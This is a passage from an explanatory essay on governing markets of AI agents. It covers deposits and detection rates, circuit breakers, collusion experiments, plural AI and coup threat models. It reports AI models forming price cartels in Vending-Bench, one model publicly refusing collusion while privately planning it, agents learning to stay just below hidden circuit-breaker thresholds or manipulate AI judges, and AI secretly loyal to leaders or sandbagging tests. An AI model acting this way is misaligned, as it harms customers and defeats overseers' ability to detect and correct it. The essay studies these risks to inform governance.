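*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for deterring companies from colluding that also applies here. The probability of a penalty multiplied by its size must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose an agent gains 100 by skipping a safety check, and the overseer catches one such case in five. If the agent forfeits a stake of 500 when caught, its expected loss is 0.2 × 500 = 100, which only equals the gain, so the stake must exceed 500 for the agent to lose on average by skipping the check.

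| Chance of detection | Stake must exceed | Expected profit from cheating if the stake is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | −150 |
| 20% | 500 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 75 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95 |

Halving the detection rate doubles the necessary stake. The calculation assumes that a cheat who is caught keeps the 100. If the market takes that back too, a stake above 400 is enough at a 20% detection rate.

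Now suppose the owner has only 300. If the market lets the agent work anyway and bills the owner for the rest after a violation, the owner goes bankrupt and the market never recovers the remaining 200. The expected loss is then 60, which leaves an expected profit of 40 from cheating. Losing 300 would deter the owner only if the overseer caught more than one case in three. The market could instead turn away anyone who can't deposit the full amount, but that would favour rich owners. An insurer could put up the deposit, but the owner would then lose little by cheating unless the insurer recovered the money from the owner or raised the premium.

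Reputation can replace part of the deposit. If expulsion would cost the owner 300 in future honest profits, a deposit of just over 200 is enough, as long as the owner can't return under another name.

False alarms raise the stake needed to deter cheating. If the overseer wrongly flags 2% of honest jobs, cheating increases an agent's chance of being penalized only by the detection rate minus that 2%. At 5% detection, the stake would have to exceed about 3,300, and an honest agent would lose about 67 per job on average, two thirds of what a cheat gains. A market with poor detection therefore can't raise its penalties until cheating stops, because honest agents would leave.

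These figures depend on a judge. Software can confirm that a payment arrived, but not that a market analysis was careful, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest an AI judge that compares the work with the contract and returns a pass or a fail. They acknowledge that agents may try to manipulate the judge. The figures also depend on the agent or its owner caring about money. An AI system that wanted control of the market might treat a lost deposit as a reasonable expense, and no deposit could compensate for a catastrophe. Deposits are better suited to deterring fraud and negligence than the worst outcomes that safety researchers worry about.

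### Charges, insurance and the price of being safe

Some harms come from ordinary use. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues propose a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. Agents would pay a fee for adding data, calculated when the data is submitted. The fee would be high for text that is 95% redundant and low for new, verifiable information.

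They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends 200 messages to arrange a trip pays 20 cents, while one that sends a million probes to find a rival's weak point pays $1,000. The tax would discourage brute-force bargaining, though the researchers say it has its own risks and downsides.

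Safety checks use computing power and take time, so careful agents may cost more than careless ones. If buyers can't tell them apart, they choose the cheaper agents, and the careful ones lose business until few remain, which economists call adverse selection. The DeepMind team proposes a safety certificate that lets its holder charge more. Suppose a careful agent costs 12 per job and a careless one costs 10. The certificate keeps the careful agent in business if buyers will pay 2 extra for it. They might pay to protect their own data, but they have less reason to when a careless agent would harm strangers instead. In that case the market would need to charge uncertified agents at least 2 per job to remove their price advantage. Setting that charge would require estimating the costs and risks of complex tasks, which Tomašev and colleagues admit is often hard to do in advance.

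Insurance is meant for cases where many agents contributed to a harm and nobody can establish which was responsible. Owners pay premiums scaled to the risk of the agent's role, and the insurer compensates the victims. If the market requires insurance for entry, insurers can also keep out agents that lack basic controls by refusing to cover them. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and new kinds of agents have none, which makes them hard to price.

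### Circuit breakers and hidden thresholds

A circuit breaker slows or stops trading when a measurement crosses a danger threshold. The measurement could be a sudden rise in the number of transactions, one group's control over a shared resource, or the rate at which agents create new tools. A mild response raises fees or limits how often certain agents can act. A severe one pauses all non-essential activity until overseers have identified the cause. Stopping a chain reaction like a financial flash crash this way also means that honest agents in the affected part of the market lose business.

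Agents can learn the threshold that trips a circuit breaker and stay below it. If a breaker trips at 1,000 transactions a minute, a group can run at 990 or spread its activity over several sub-markets. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this, so they want the triggers to change and stay secret, as in a financial audit.

Overseers can keep the triggers secret and still deter violations if the penalties are public. A tax authority, for example, publishes its fines but not how it chooses which returns to examine. However, agents that trade every second can test a hidden rule many more times than a taxpayer can, so overseers would have to change the rule often. Each change makes it harder for an honest owner to know why the market stopped its agent.

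### Limits on power, and who would enforce them

A group of agents could grow rich enough to resist correction. Under the DeepMind framework, any agent, owner or coalition that gathers an outsized share of computing power or influence would therefore be flagged, inspected and taxed on the excess. Choosing the threshold is hard, since a popular service and a power-seeking coalition may look alike while they grow.

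A well-run market may also make its members more capable as a group. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a market where agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to their contributions. The agents gradually developed specialised roles, and the researchers applied the system to mathematics, finance and hardware design. They built it to improve performance, and they think that better coordination rules, as well as better models, could raise capability. If so, the operator of a safety market would be strengthening the group whose growth it is supposed to limit.

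Registries, judges and circuit breakers also give power to whoever runs them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture this infrastructure and then disable it or use it as a weapon. They call for ways to keep the governors accountable but don't supply a design. Their paper *Virtual Agent Economies* describes identifiers that work without a central authority, whereas their *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a central directory. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes separating the powers to write rules, carry out tasks and judge the results, though his foundation promotes the blockchain on which this would run.

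### How agents behave when profit is the score

Price-fixing is a good test for a market of agents because each agent can follow its owner's instructions while customers pay too much. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes simulations in which Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later found the same with agents built on language models, and found that small changes in harmless-looking instructions altered how far prices rose.

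More recent agents have been bolder. Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In its Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there in early 2026. According to Claude World, it persuaded all three competitors, two of them from other developers, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

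In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models in the Arena to initiate price collusion. In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. NeuronFeed describes a case in which Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so a market overseer who read only the emails would have missed the plan.

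Cartels can also collapse without a regulator's help. In a July 2026 contest, the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Reece (2026). Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. The cut saved customers one cent a bottle, but they still paid 43% more than the wholesale price.

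These simulations involve a handful of competitors scored only on money. They don't measure how often agents would collude for a real shop whose owner had forbidden it, but they make it hard to assume that competition among agents will protect customers by itself.

Bargaining among unequal agents poses a different problem, because people with weaker agents may get worse deals without noticing. In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell real items for 69 of its employees in an experiment called Project Deal. In some runs, it randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. People with the stronger model got better prices, Baronchelli reports, and in two simulated runs the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people with weaker agents rated the fairness of their deals about the same as the others did.

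*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving every user the same budget of agent currency, so that wealth doesn't decide who wins an auction. But as Tomašev and colleagues recognise, a better negotiator gets more for the same money, so equal budgets would not close the gap that Project Deal found. A reputation system that depends on complaints would also miss the gap, because the people who lost out didn't know they had.

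### A test with fines

The most direct test of enforcement comes from a research group responding to the DeepMind team's call for such work. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling groups of agents with a "governance graph", a map of who may act, what overseers can observe, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. In a companion paper, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues applied one to a Cournot market, in which companies choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

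They based their market on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which a language model ran each of two companies that could make the same two products. In the version where collusion was clearest, each company could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity produced.

With those numbers, two companies that simply respond to each other each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price settles near 63, and each company earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, with each making only its cheaper product and leaving the other to its rival, the most profitable quantity is 60 units each. The price then rises to 70, and each company earns 1,800 a round, about 356 more. Lin and colleagues' agents could not message each other and had no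 instructions to collude, but they divided the market in all ten runs. They often produced more than a perfect cartel would have.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the newer models GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings used the same model on both sides, and three used different models. They ran 90 games under each of three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion, the second put a written ban in each agent's prompt, and the third used a governance graph that could move a company from good standing to a warning, then a fine, then suspension, with ways back at each stage.

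A program called the Oracle checked the published figures for signs of collusion, using fixed thresholds rather than a language model. A second program, the Controller, applied the listed penalties and recorded them in a permanent log. Fines began at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. On a profit of $1,800, a 35% fine is $630. That fine alone would make dividing the market unprofitable only if the Oracle detected more than about 56% of the rounds in which it happened. With a 100% fine, the required detection rate would fall to about 20%.

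| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). The governance graph lowered the score in all six pairings, but this took a lot of enforcement. There were 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs. Fines averaged nearly five per run, so the penalties reduced collusion without ending it.

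How much customers gained is less certain. The collusion score measures how much each company specialises and how much one company dominates each product, and the Oracle monitors both. Two companies could do well on both measures by making equal amounts of every product but too little in total, which would still raise prices. The Oracle also checks for synchronised changes in output, which the score doesn't measure. Profits fell under the governance graph, but partly because of the fines.

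Mixing models did not noticeably reduce collusion. With no rules, mixed pairs averaged 3.2 on the collusion score and same-model pairs averaged 3.0. This gives some reason to doubt Drexler's advice to combine varied systems, though the game also had repeated rounds and visible actions, two conditions he thought would make collusion easier.

The governance graph is public and each agent receives a notice of its status every round, whereas the DeepMind team would keep the triggers secret. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game their fixed thresholds, and they list larger markets and direct communication between companies as the next things to test. Detection was about as easy as it could be, because there were only two companies and every quantity was visible. In an open market with thousands of agents, detection would probably be rarer, and penalties would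 have to be larger to compensate.

### Several platforms and no common court

A governance graph works only on agents within its reach. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Suppose a shopper's Muse pays a seller's agent on another company's platform and the goods never arrive. Meta can suspend the Muse, but it can't seize a deposit the other platform holds or revoke a credential that platform issued. The other company might also be reluctant to punish an agent that brings in business.

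Adverse selection could affect competing platforms as well as agents, since a platform that demands large deposits and slow checks may lose customers to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements so that badly behaved agents have no safe haven, and the same reasoning applies to companies within one country. A single operator would solve the problem of disputes but make capture much more damaging.

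Baronchelli would give different powers to different institutions, as human markets do. His practical test is whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm. Bargains between Muse and another company's agent would be a good case for this test, because no single company's terms of service can settle a dispute over them.

### Preparation or promotion

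Both DeepMind papers mainly call for preparation. *Virtual Agent Economies* assumes that an agent economy is coming and considers how to make it steerable and safe. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for research on market design, test environments and oversight, and says many of its measures are not yet fully developed. That was still true in the autumn of 2026, when Franklin and Rachman (2026) introduced a conversation about swarms of agents in *Q&A* by remarking that agents had arrived before the governance for them. Franklin is a co-author of both DeepMind papers.

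An advocate of distributed AI can fairly cite the sentence about a more governable substrate. It supports the argument that if the market has working gates, identities and penalties, many agents may be easier to govern than one AGI. The Cournot experiment gives that condition some support on a very small scale. Neither paper argues that anyone should move developers from a single AGI to a network.

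*Distributional AGI Safety* also warns that if common standards make it almost effortless to connect agents, the agent economy's complexity could grow faster than its safety infrastructure. Advocacy that makes agent networks cheaper and more popular would add to this risk. Funding identity registries, test markets and ways to settle disputes between platforms would reduce it, and these would be useful whether or not the forecast of a patchwork AGI comes true.

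## The case for many AIs as a check on concentrated power

Whoever runs the registry and circuit breakers of an agent market has power over everyone who trades there. The technologist and science fiction author Ramez Naam thinks that concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI in general, and that people would be safer if very many of them had their own capable AI, an arrangement he calls "plural AI". Unlike Drexler's argument about how developers build AI, Naam's is about who controls it, so it supports distributed architectures only to the extent that architecture affects control.

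### Naam's plural AI

*Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) describes two visions of a safe future. In the Singleton vision, the most trustworthy developers build one extremely powerful AI before anyone else does, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the Plural vision, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and people are safe because no person or group can overpower the rest.

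Some people in AI safety defend a milder version of the Singleton idea. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a global pause on AI development but wants a fallback in case countries can't agree on one. In that fallback, the companies that take safety most seriously would get as far ahead as they could, stop together just short of superintelligence, and use their lead to work on alignment. They would release the result just before less careful rivals caught up. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this is in practice the same as an open bid for dominance, because in both cases people sure of their own good intentions race to get ahead of everyone else.

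Naam bases his case against the Singleton on history. He argues that over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while plural societies have been more resilient and have done more for people's freedom and well-being. He accepts that a plural world would bring accidents and malicious use, but the printing press and the internet brought both, and he thinks they improved life overall. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who say AI is too dangerous to spread widely.

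In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, an interview with the website Superalignment, Naam (2026) describes how having many AIs would protect people. Defenders need broad access to AI to secure their own systems. A hospital that can't use a strong model to find the holes in its software, for example, has to hope that no attacker has one. Naam also thinks that competition among several companies with closed models is far less risky than a single laboratory, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the risk further. He would also like people to use their AIs to check one another's.

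Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Criminal use of AI would not be enough, since he expects people to misuse every technology. Many researchers who want few systems and close inspection believe there is a real possibility that a model could threaten humanity without human help, so they could agree with Naam about tyranny and still reject his conclusion.

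Naam's historical argument has two weaknesses. The first is his choice of comparisons. Rod Deyo, a reader, commented under the essay that diversity isn't automatically good, and gave the example of a world with many kinds of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second is that the claim that AI would free a ruler from depending on human soldiers and officials is a forecast, as the fear of runaway AI is. Naam dismisses that fear as largely hypothetical and says the fear of concentrated power has more than a century of history behind it, but the rulers in that history depended on those people.

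### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sets out that forecast in detail. Even dictators need other people to fight, govern and work for them, and those people can refuse. Forethought, a research organisation, considers what would happen if AI surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. They could also give AI systems secret loyalties, which those systems would build into their successors. Or they could keep the most powerful abilities for themselves, which is the danger that Naam's proposal addresses most directly. It could develop as follows:

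1. The number of leading AI developers shrinks. Training costs rise, the leader uses AI to speed up its own research, or a government merges the companies into one project.
2. Access narrows inside the remaining developers. They withhold dangerous abilities from the public and from most employees, but a chief executive or head of state demands unrestricted use. Once AI does the research, few other people need access.
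3. Someone with that access has the AI design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political takeover. Outsiders may not know how capable it is, because its owner can tell it to do badly on tests.

Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so plotters would not have to defeat a whole army.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of an AI system equal to a human worker, if each copy needed only as much computation as a human brain. The copies could work about five times as many hours as people do, making them equivalent to 5 billion to 50 billion workers. This workforce would be an enormous multi-agent system. It would also make a coup possible, with one person commanding all of it in the extreme case.

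Forethought shares Naam's fear but would limit who gets which AI abilities. It would make strategic and political analysis widely available, and give hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems. It would give abilities useful for AI research to employees and auditors, and have several government bodies oversee military research. This would prevent any one group from having exclusive access, while still keeping weapons research from the public.

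### One system or many, one owner or many

Architecture and ownership can be combined in four ways.

| | One owner | Many owners |
|---|---|---|
| **One general system** | A company runs a single general agent, and its leaders decide what the agent does. | Several companies each run a general agent. They can check one another while their abilities are similar. |
| **Many limited agents** | A company runs a thousand agents, and its leaders decide what all of them do. | Agents with different owners work and trade together. They disperse power if they also depend on different model developers. |

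Suppose a chief executive wants to break into a defence network. The executive could give the order to a single general agent or to the orchestrator of a thousand agents. If the agents are obedient, the executive needs no consent from anyone outside their own office in either case. Dividing the work may even hide its purpose, because each agent sees only a small, innocent-looking part. The agents' messages might reveal the plan, but the company owns the logs and could keep them from outsiders.

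A modular design can limit power inside one company if different people control the parts. Forethought recommends that separate human teams control different stages of AI development, and that large groups of military AI systems act only with the approval of several people. Separate components give those people natural places to intervene. But a company could also require three people to approve the actions of a single general agent, so the protection comes mainly from the approval requirement rather than the modular design.

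Suppose three companies each have one general agent of about the same ability. If a government suspects that one agent is secretly loyal to its company's chief executive, it can have the other two inspect that agent's code and watch its behaviour, even if none of the three has a modular design. Forethought argues that developers with similar abilities could monitor one another's systems in this way when the stakes are high.

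Many people could also jointly own a single system and vote on what it does. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) distinguishes this from giving people their own AI systems. A vote would remove the dictator but let the majority impose its choices on everyone else, and Dickens wants to protect individual liberty.

Agents with many owners may still depend on one developer. Suppose ten suppliers each provide a tenth of an army's autonomous drones, and one developer has secretly made its model loyal to itself. That developer controls 10% of the drones if each supplier uses a different developer's model, but all of them if every supplier uses its model. Forethought gives the same warning and recommends that several independent AI projects supply the systems used to design and pilot military AI. In a consumer market, millions of people could own agents while two or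 three laboratories supplied the models. Efforts to disperse power therefore need to count independent developers as well as agents and their owners.

### When rivals are no longer equal

Rival companies can check one another only while none is far ahead. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in ability. If a company three months ahead began doing research ten times faster, three months of its work would produce two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If that company were Anthropic, governments might have to "rely entirely on *Claude*" for protection from Claude, as Cotra puts it.

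Cotra points out that keeping the companies level would also tighten the race, leaving them less time for alignment and control, and that parity is hard to engineer anyway. Forethought accepts that a single central project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and protect its models better from theft, though Forethought would avoid centralising unless this were necessary to reduce other risks.

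Cotra is more interested in two other measures. Companies would have to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. They would also have to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop anyone from secretly changing this. A third party would check that they complied. Both measures would work equally well for one general agent and for a network.

Dickens sketches a way to preserve the balance of power as AI improves. Everyone first gets a personal assistant that falls short of superintelligence. Developers then make each new generation only slightly better, so that it could not defeat all the previous generation's AIs combined. They distribute each generation to everyone before starting on the next. A developer that kept a new generation for itself would risk a fight it could not win against the rest of the world.

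Dickens gives this plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of working, and would rather have a treaty to pause AI development. The plan would require stopping developers from advancing too fast, which would take an international agreement, monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down data centres. If attack is easier than defence, some people could also use their personal AI to do catastrophic damage, even if everyone shares the technology equally. Dickens adds that even if power were successfully dispersed, there would be a serious risk of conflict, because many superintelligent agents with different goals could fight or threaten one another.

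### Do interchangeable parts keep markets open?

Architecture could still affect ownership indirectly. If AI systems consist of replaceable parts that communicate through open protocols, a new company can enter the market by making one good part, and a customer can replace a supplier without rebuilding the system. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, a 2025 position paper, argues that shared protocols would lower barriers to entry and give developers a real choice of agents. Naam also relies on easy switching and, according to his interviewers, argues that language models lack the network effects that tied people to operating systems and that switching costs can stay near zero.

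Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that apps there commonly used several models at once, and that new models gained users quickly, then levelled off within weeks. The start-up Lindy also reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

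Most OpenRouter customers nevertheless stayed with expensive models. The same paper cites a study of usage between May and September 2025, when closed models processed about 80% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. This finding compares different models, and better models tend to cost more, so customers may have stayed for the extra quality, not because they were unable to leave.

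Switching models is probably harder outside OpenRouter. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's buyers as the market's most sensitive to price and ability. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data, and according to the paper, companies that have already tested a model in their own systems are likely to switch more slowly.

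A rival can limit a company's power over prices without taking its customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have anchored those of other Chinese providers since early 2025, even for customers who never switched. But price competition gives buyers leverage only over products on sale, so it wouldn't stop a company from keeping its strongest model for its own executives.

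Customers can also remain dependent on a platform that uses open protocols. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* finds that the Model Context Protocol lowers switching costs, but that products built around it still partly use their own methods for handling logins and choosing models. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes agent platforms from Amazon, OpenAI and Google as "walled gardens" that could divide the market among existing companies. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) notes that such platforms can keep out fraudulent agents and insure customers against mistakes, so people may have good reasons to choose them.

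Agents might also help people leave closed platforms. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that an agent can use a service through its ordinary website even if the owner provides no way for other software to connect. However, terms of service often forbid this, and customers could become dependent on the agent's framework instead.

The OpenRouter evidence mostly concerns customers switching from one general model to another, which doesn't require a modular design. Open protocols may do more for companies that make specialised parts, such as a document reader, but they don't make a frontier model cheaper to train. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A company without that much money can still sell parts, but its customers will depend on the few developers that can afford to train frontier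 models.

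## The case against steering

If most networks of agents will depend on a few companies that can afford to train frontier models, advocates might do better to supervise those companies than to promote networks. Opponents of steering also expect competition to merge separate parts into general agents, point to dangers that arise only when agents interact, and think one system from a known developer is easier to hold to account. Some want fewer powerful systems, while others would prepare for networks of agents without promoting them.

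### Why separate parts might merge

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern distinguishes a tool AI, which gives people information to act on, from an agent AI, which acts by itself. A mapping app that suggests a route is a tool, and a car that drives the route is an agent. Some researchers had hoped to make powerful AI safe by building only tools. Gwern thinks this approach is unstable because agents will be more useful and more intelligent than tools.

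Agents are more useful partly because people are slow. If an AI system takes an hour to write a plan and a person takes another hour to check it, dropping the check doubles the speed. If a better system writes the plan in six minutes and the check still takes an hour, dropping the check makes the job 11 times as fast. The pressure to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves. The person may also stop improving the result. Gwern says that by about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games of "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of chess programs.

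The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more when it can choose what to try. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions not in those records. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. He accepts that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

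Gwern's argument doesn't require the agent to be a single system. Four agents that prepare a financial report without human help would fit it as well as one would. His essay therefore counts more against the human checks in Drexler's open agencies and the DeepMind team's markets than against the division of work.

The argument for merging comes from Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, a reply to Drexler. Ngo sees a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He gives several reasons to expect the unified agent to win:

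- Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.
- People don't know the best way to connect the parts of a mind. Training a whole system together already tended to beat designs in which people specified each part.
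- Different tasks need many of the same abilities, so it is wasteful to build those abilities into each service separately. A single system could also learn new tasks quickly, without retraining.

Ngo also argues that a set of services could turn into an agent. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI proposes or the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The services then become one system that decides and acts, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous. The orchestrator is especially worrying because it needs a broad understanding of the world and must follow long-term plans. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the orchestrator from bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether such a design could compete.

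### What has happened to the premises

Ngo wrote before ChatGPT existed, and Gwern's main examples are older still. Their premises have fared differently since then.

| Premise | Later events |
|---|---|
| People prefer AI that acts to AI that only advises | Borne out. Millions of people use agents such as Muse and Codex. |
| Competition removes human checks | Partly borne out. Some users now delegate tasks that would take a person more than a day's work, though this doesn't show how carefully they check the results. |
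| Services that need the same abilities merge into one model | Largely borne out. One language model now does many of these jobs. |
| Connections learned in training beat connections that people design | Mixed. More planning now happens inside the model, but agents still often exchange messages that people can read. |
| One agent with the full context beats several with part of it | Doubtful. Developers often give long jobs to groups of agents. |

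The first premise has the clearest support. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies make AI more agentic because customers want it. It adds that developers can't simply choose to keep a system docile, because training it to be more effective also tends to make it act more like an agent.

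The last premise has run into a practical problem. A post on Cal Newport's website, *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, explains that an agent's prompt, which is built from its notes, becomes cluttered on a long job even if the software summarises the notes. One remedy is to hand parts of the job to sub-agents that start with short prompts. In *AI Colonies Are Coming*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2026) says the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can do together, rather than what each can do alone.

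Abilities have therefore merged inside the model, while the number of agents running that model has grown. Ngo expected unified agents to replace groups of services, but the groups have survived, often with one general model in every role. Such groups can still give advocates of distributed AI readable messages and separate critics, but they lack most of the protection that comes from components that can't do much by themselves.

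Steering could still be worthwhile even if services would eventually merge. Ngo thinks a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified one. But he advises technical researchers to focus on unified agents, because cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes more risk (5 percentage points) than cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths (4.5 points).

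The same figures can support steering. If the risk were 50% with a unified agent and 5% with services, making services ten percentage points more likely would lower the overall risk by 4.5 points. These figures are only illustrative. The benefit would also have to last, because if unified agents overtook the services two years later, steering would have delayed the higher risk by only two years. Drexler thinks people could use that time, and the services, to prevent dangerous agents. Ngo thinks this would take global coordination, which people are generally bad at.

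### Hazards that need more than one agent

Another objection is that distributed systems create dangers of their own. The standard catalogue of these is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It divides failures into three kinds, according to the agents' objectives and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it. For example, two AI drivers may both want to let an ambulance through, but one follows the American rule and pulls to the right while the other follows the Indian rule and pulls to the left. When Hammond and colleagues simulated this with language models trained on the different rules, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, while models without that training failed in two.

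Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. For example, an assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If many assistants did this, restaurants would be fully booked but have empty tables.

Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised profit margins by 28%, apparently because the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

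Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hide or lack information that others need | Two agents bluff about their limits and miss a deal that would have helped both |
| Network effects | A small fault spreads, or a change in who deals with whom alters the whole group | A news story becomes less accurate each time another AI rewrites it |
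| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad traits | Agents that deceive their rivals win more business, so more people use them |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon drove a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't take back a threat | An automated system retaliates for an attack that never happened |
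| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Each agent carries out one harmless-looking step in making a dangerous chemical |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents, or reach many agents through one | Each agent collects a little private information, and together they reveal a secret |

The evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others. Feedback loops and spreading faults have already caused problems in financial markets and computer networks, but Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent or displayed collective agency that posed an obvious risk.

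The catalogue can't show that distributed AI is more dangerous overall, because Hammond and colleagues did not set out to compare it with the alternative. They excluded any risk that a single system would pose in much the same way, including the basic problem of aligning it. They also say they almost entirely neglect the potential benefits of many agents, which they say include greater robustness and new ways of making individual agents safe.

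Most of these hazards also don't depend on whether each company's AI is modular. If ten companies each ran one general agent, those agents could still fight over resources, fix prices or react to one another in a loop. Splitting one company's agent into parts mainly adds miscoordination, errors that spread between parts, and new openings for attackers. The catalogue is therefore a stronger argument against an open market of agents than against modules inside one product.

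*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) takes this reply further by addressing the objection, which it traces to Bostrom's work, that one well-aligned system is easier to make safe than a poorly understood group of systems. It argues that a powerful system will have to deal with other agents and people whatever its developers intended. They can either design it for those interactions or discover the problems after release, when they are hardest to fix. This is a good reason to test how agents behave around others, but a weaker reason to create more agents, and the paper accepts that decentralisation offers no guarantees.

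### When restraint loses

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates another danger with the example of a fishing fleet. A hundred boats set out and hear a radio warning that whales are nearby. Ninety turn back, some out of concern for the whales and some for fear of a fine. The other ten carry on and come home with a catch. The example suggests that fewer boats will turn back next time, because those that did went without a catch.

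They expect AI agents to face the same temptation, without the fines and reputations that restrain people. Some agents will be well aligned, some will have different values, and some will have owners who deliberately gave them no scruples. Good behaviour then puts an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose a tenth of the agents are unscrupulous and earn 10% more than the rest in every round, and business shifts in proportion to earnings. After 24 rounds they would have more than half of the business, although no agent had changed its values. A penalty that cancelled the 10% advantage would keep their share at a tenth.

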